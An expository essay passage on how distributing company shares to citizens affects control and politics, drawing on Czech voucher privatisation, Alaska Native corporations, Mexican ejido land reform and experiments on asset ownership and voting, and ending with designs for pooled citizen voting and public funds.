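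A few funds with large stakes should have been able to supervise companies in a way that millions of scattered owners could not, but hardly anyone supervised the funds. Banks ran many of the largest funds, and a bank that lent money to a company was reluctant to upset its managers. Other fund managers found that they could make more by looting companies, a practice Czechs called tunnelling, than by improving them.

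Suppose a manager owns 2% of a fund, and the fund owns 20% of a factory. He gets the factory to sell a machine worth $1 million to his private firm for $100,000. His firm gains $900,000 and the factory loses the same amount, but his share of the loss is only $3,600. The fund's other investors lose $176,400 between them. If there are 50,000 of them, each loses about $3.50, so none of them has a financial reason to hire a lawyer.

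The Czech Republic, which became a separate country in 1993, had no independent regulator for its stock market until 1998. By then, many funds had turned themselves into ordinary companies to escape the rules on funds. Kožený had moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for defrauding his investors.

Stijn Claessens and Simeon Djankov studied 706 Czech companies between 1992 and 1997 and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and productive. This fits the view that someone has to own enough of a company to make supervising its managers worth the trouble, although large investors may simply have bought the best companies.

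### Shares that nobody could sell

In 1971, the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by creating companies for them to own. The settlement provided 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mostly for 12 regional corporations and about 200 village ones. Each of roughly 80,000 people received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation. The shares carried votes, unlike the later oil dividend, but their owners could not sell them for 20 years.

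As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get the land with them. Congress changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so. More than 50 years after the settlement, Alaska Natives still control the regional corporations, whereas most Russians had lost any stake in industry within a few years.

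Keeping the shares did not guarantee an income. The economist Steve Colt calculated that by 1993 the regional corporations had lost about $380 million running businesses, around 80% of the cash they had started with. Bering Straits, one of the poorest, sought bankruptcy protection in 1986. But Cook Inlet Region made some very good investments and in 2000 paid about $50,000 to each person with 100 shares. Each corporation has to share 70% of its income from timber and minerals with the other regions, which narrows the differences.

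The ban also kept shareholders from punishing bad managers by selling, and kept rivals from buying a failing corporation cheaply and replacing its managers. Shareholders could only try to vote their directors out.

The 1971 law gave no shares to people born after it passed. They could inherit shares or receive them as gifts from relatives, and shareholders in some corporations have since voted to issue them new ones. Those who voted for this accepted smaller dividends, so children without shares depended on existing shareholders' generosity.

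### Land without full title

Mexico's rulers kept people dependent by restricting what they could do with their property. After the revolution of 1910, governments gave about half the country's land to peasant communities called *ejidos*. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed from 1929 to 2000 under various names, handed out most of it. Members could farm their plots, but they could not legally sell, rent or mortgage them, and they could lose a plot by leaving it unused for two years. Since no private bank would accept the land as security, members had to ask government agencies for credit, and often for seed and fertiliser too.

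Michael Albertus and co-authors argued in *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (2016) that this served the PRI's interests. The government distributed more land in election years and where rural unrest seemed more likely. Support for the party later declined more slowly in states that had received more land, but those states' economies also grew more slowly.

From 1993, the government gave ejido members certificates for their individual plots, which made it much easier to rent or sell them. It took 14 years to cover the country, so Alain de Janvry, Marco Gonzalez-Navarro and Elisabeth Sadoulet could compare how the same places voted before and after the certificates arrived. In a 2014 study, they found that support for the pro-market National Action Party (PAN) rose by 6.8% of its average share of the vote. For a party averaging 30%, that would mean a rise to about 32%.

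The shift was largest where farmers had the most to gain from free markets, and voters did not reward whichever party had given them the certificates. They seem to have voted for their interests as owners rather than out of gratitude. The same researchers, with Kyle Emerick, found that families with certificates, who no longer had to keep working the land to prove it was theirs, were 28% more likely to have a member who had migrated.

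Alaska's corporations show that a ban on selling does not necessarily create this kind of dependence. Their shareholders did not need an official's approval to keep their shares and could vote against any governor without losing a dividend. Mexican peasants were vulnerable because the people who wanted their votes also controlled their credit and could take away their land.

### What shares and cash do to votes

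Shortly before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes people's politics. They recruited 1,345 voters and gave a randomly chosen group Israeli or Palestinian assets worth about $50 or $100, or money to invest in them. They encouraged this group to trade for up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they reported that this moved about 4 to 6% of votes towards parties that favoured the peace process. The assets were too small for anyone to profit much from an election result. Jha and Shayo think following the market made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy.

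Owning shares may also make people less willing to support redistribution. Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave people in England money to invest in the stock market and found that they moved to the right on questions about equality and personal responsibility. If owning shares had this effect across a whole country, voters might become less willing to pay for a grant to people who had lost their shares.

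Regular cash seems to have had less effect on politics. From late 2020, the research group OpenResearch, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, paid 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. It gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. David Broockman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment made little or no difference to whether people voted, which party they preferred or how much redistribution they wanted.

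The two experiments differ too much to show that $50 of shares has a larger political effect than $36,000 of cash. The Israeli participants had a reason to look at financial news every week during an election campaign, while the Americans could spend the money without thinking about politics. Jha and Shayo also measured support for peace, whereas Broockman's team mostly measured participation and views about domestic policy.

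Neither experiment can show how people would vote if they had no wages. Most participants had other income, including the Americans, who on average worked only an hour or two less each week. More importantly, no politician could stop the payments or take the shares. If someone's whole income came from shares that parliament could tax away, she would have a much stronger reason to vote, and a politician would have a much stronger reason to threaten her.

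### Which designs would give owners control

Limits on sale have the best record of keeping ownership spread out, but they leave owners stuck with bad managers. A right to exchange shares for other shares, but not for cash, would have helped the shareholders of Bering Straits. It would also have let outsiders buy into the Alaska Native corporations, which their owners did not want. Machines in a diversified national portfolio do not have the same meaning as ancestral land, so a right to exchange shares would probably suit such a portfolio better.

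Trammell and Ho note that voting shares cost slightly more than non-voting ones. An investor who expects her vote to make no difference has little reason to pay the extra, so a government that wants citizens to control companies will have to give them voting shares and make voting easy.

Pooling does the most to increase the weight of small owners' votes. Suppose citizens own 40% of a company and institutions own 60%. If both groups vote at 2025 turnout rates, citizens cast only about 20% of the votes. If a citizens' association votes all the citizens' shares except those whose owners opt out, citizens cast about 47% and need only a few allies to replace the board.

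Such an association could become as careless or corrupt as a Czech fund. Czechs could choose among more than 400 funds, but competition did not protect them, because the funds both held and voted their shares. A safer rule would let an association vote its members' shares but never hold or sell them. An independent office would keep the list of owners, since managers in Russia were able to falsify such lists. Members could then move their votes to another association without first recovering their shares from the old one.

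Company managers need separate rules. The law could require a vote of the other shareholders before a company does business with anyone who controls it. Such a vote would have exposed the sale of the $1 million machine. Trammell and Ho suggest that small shareholders might also have a veto over some changes in company policy. A veto would give minority shareholders real bargaining power, but a rival could pay a few of them to block useful decisions.

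A public fund avoids the need to organise millions of owners. Trammell and Ho think it could be a cheap way for citizens to act together as shareholders. Norway's fund votes at thousands of company meetings a year and normally publishes its decisions five days in advance, so Norwegians can see what it does in their name. But it rarely owns enough of a company to decide a vote alone. In November 2025, it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, and Tesla's shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the vote.

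A national fund with larger stakes could win such votes, but a government that captured the fund would control the companies too. Individual ownership with votes pooled through associations is harder to capture, because a government would have to win over many associations, and owners could leave any that gave in. This arrangement costs more to run and would still need a new grant of shares for each generation.

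Citizens who elected the directors of power and computing companies would have something a government needed. Their directors could refuse to supply a ruler who cancelled elections, which would work like a strike without giving every citizen an off switch. But the directors would have to risk arrest, and the ruler could send police to run the machines without them.
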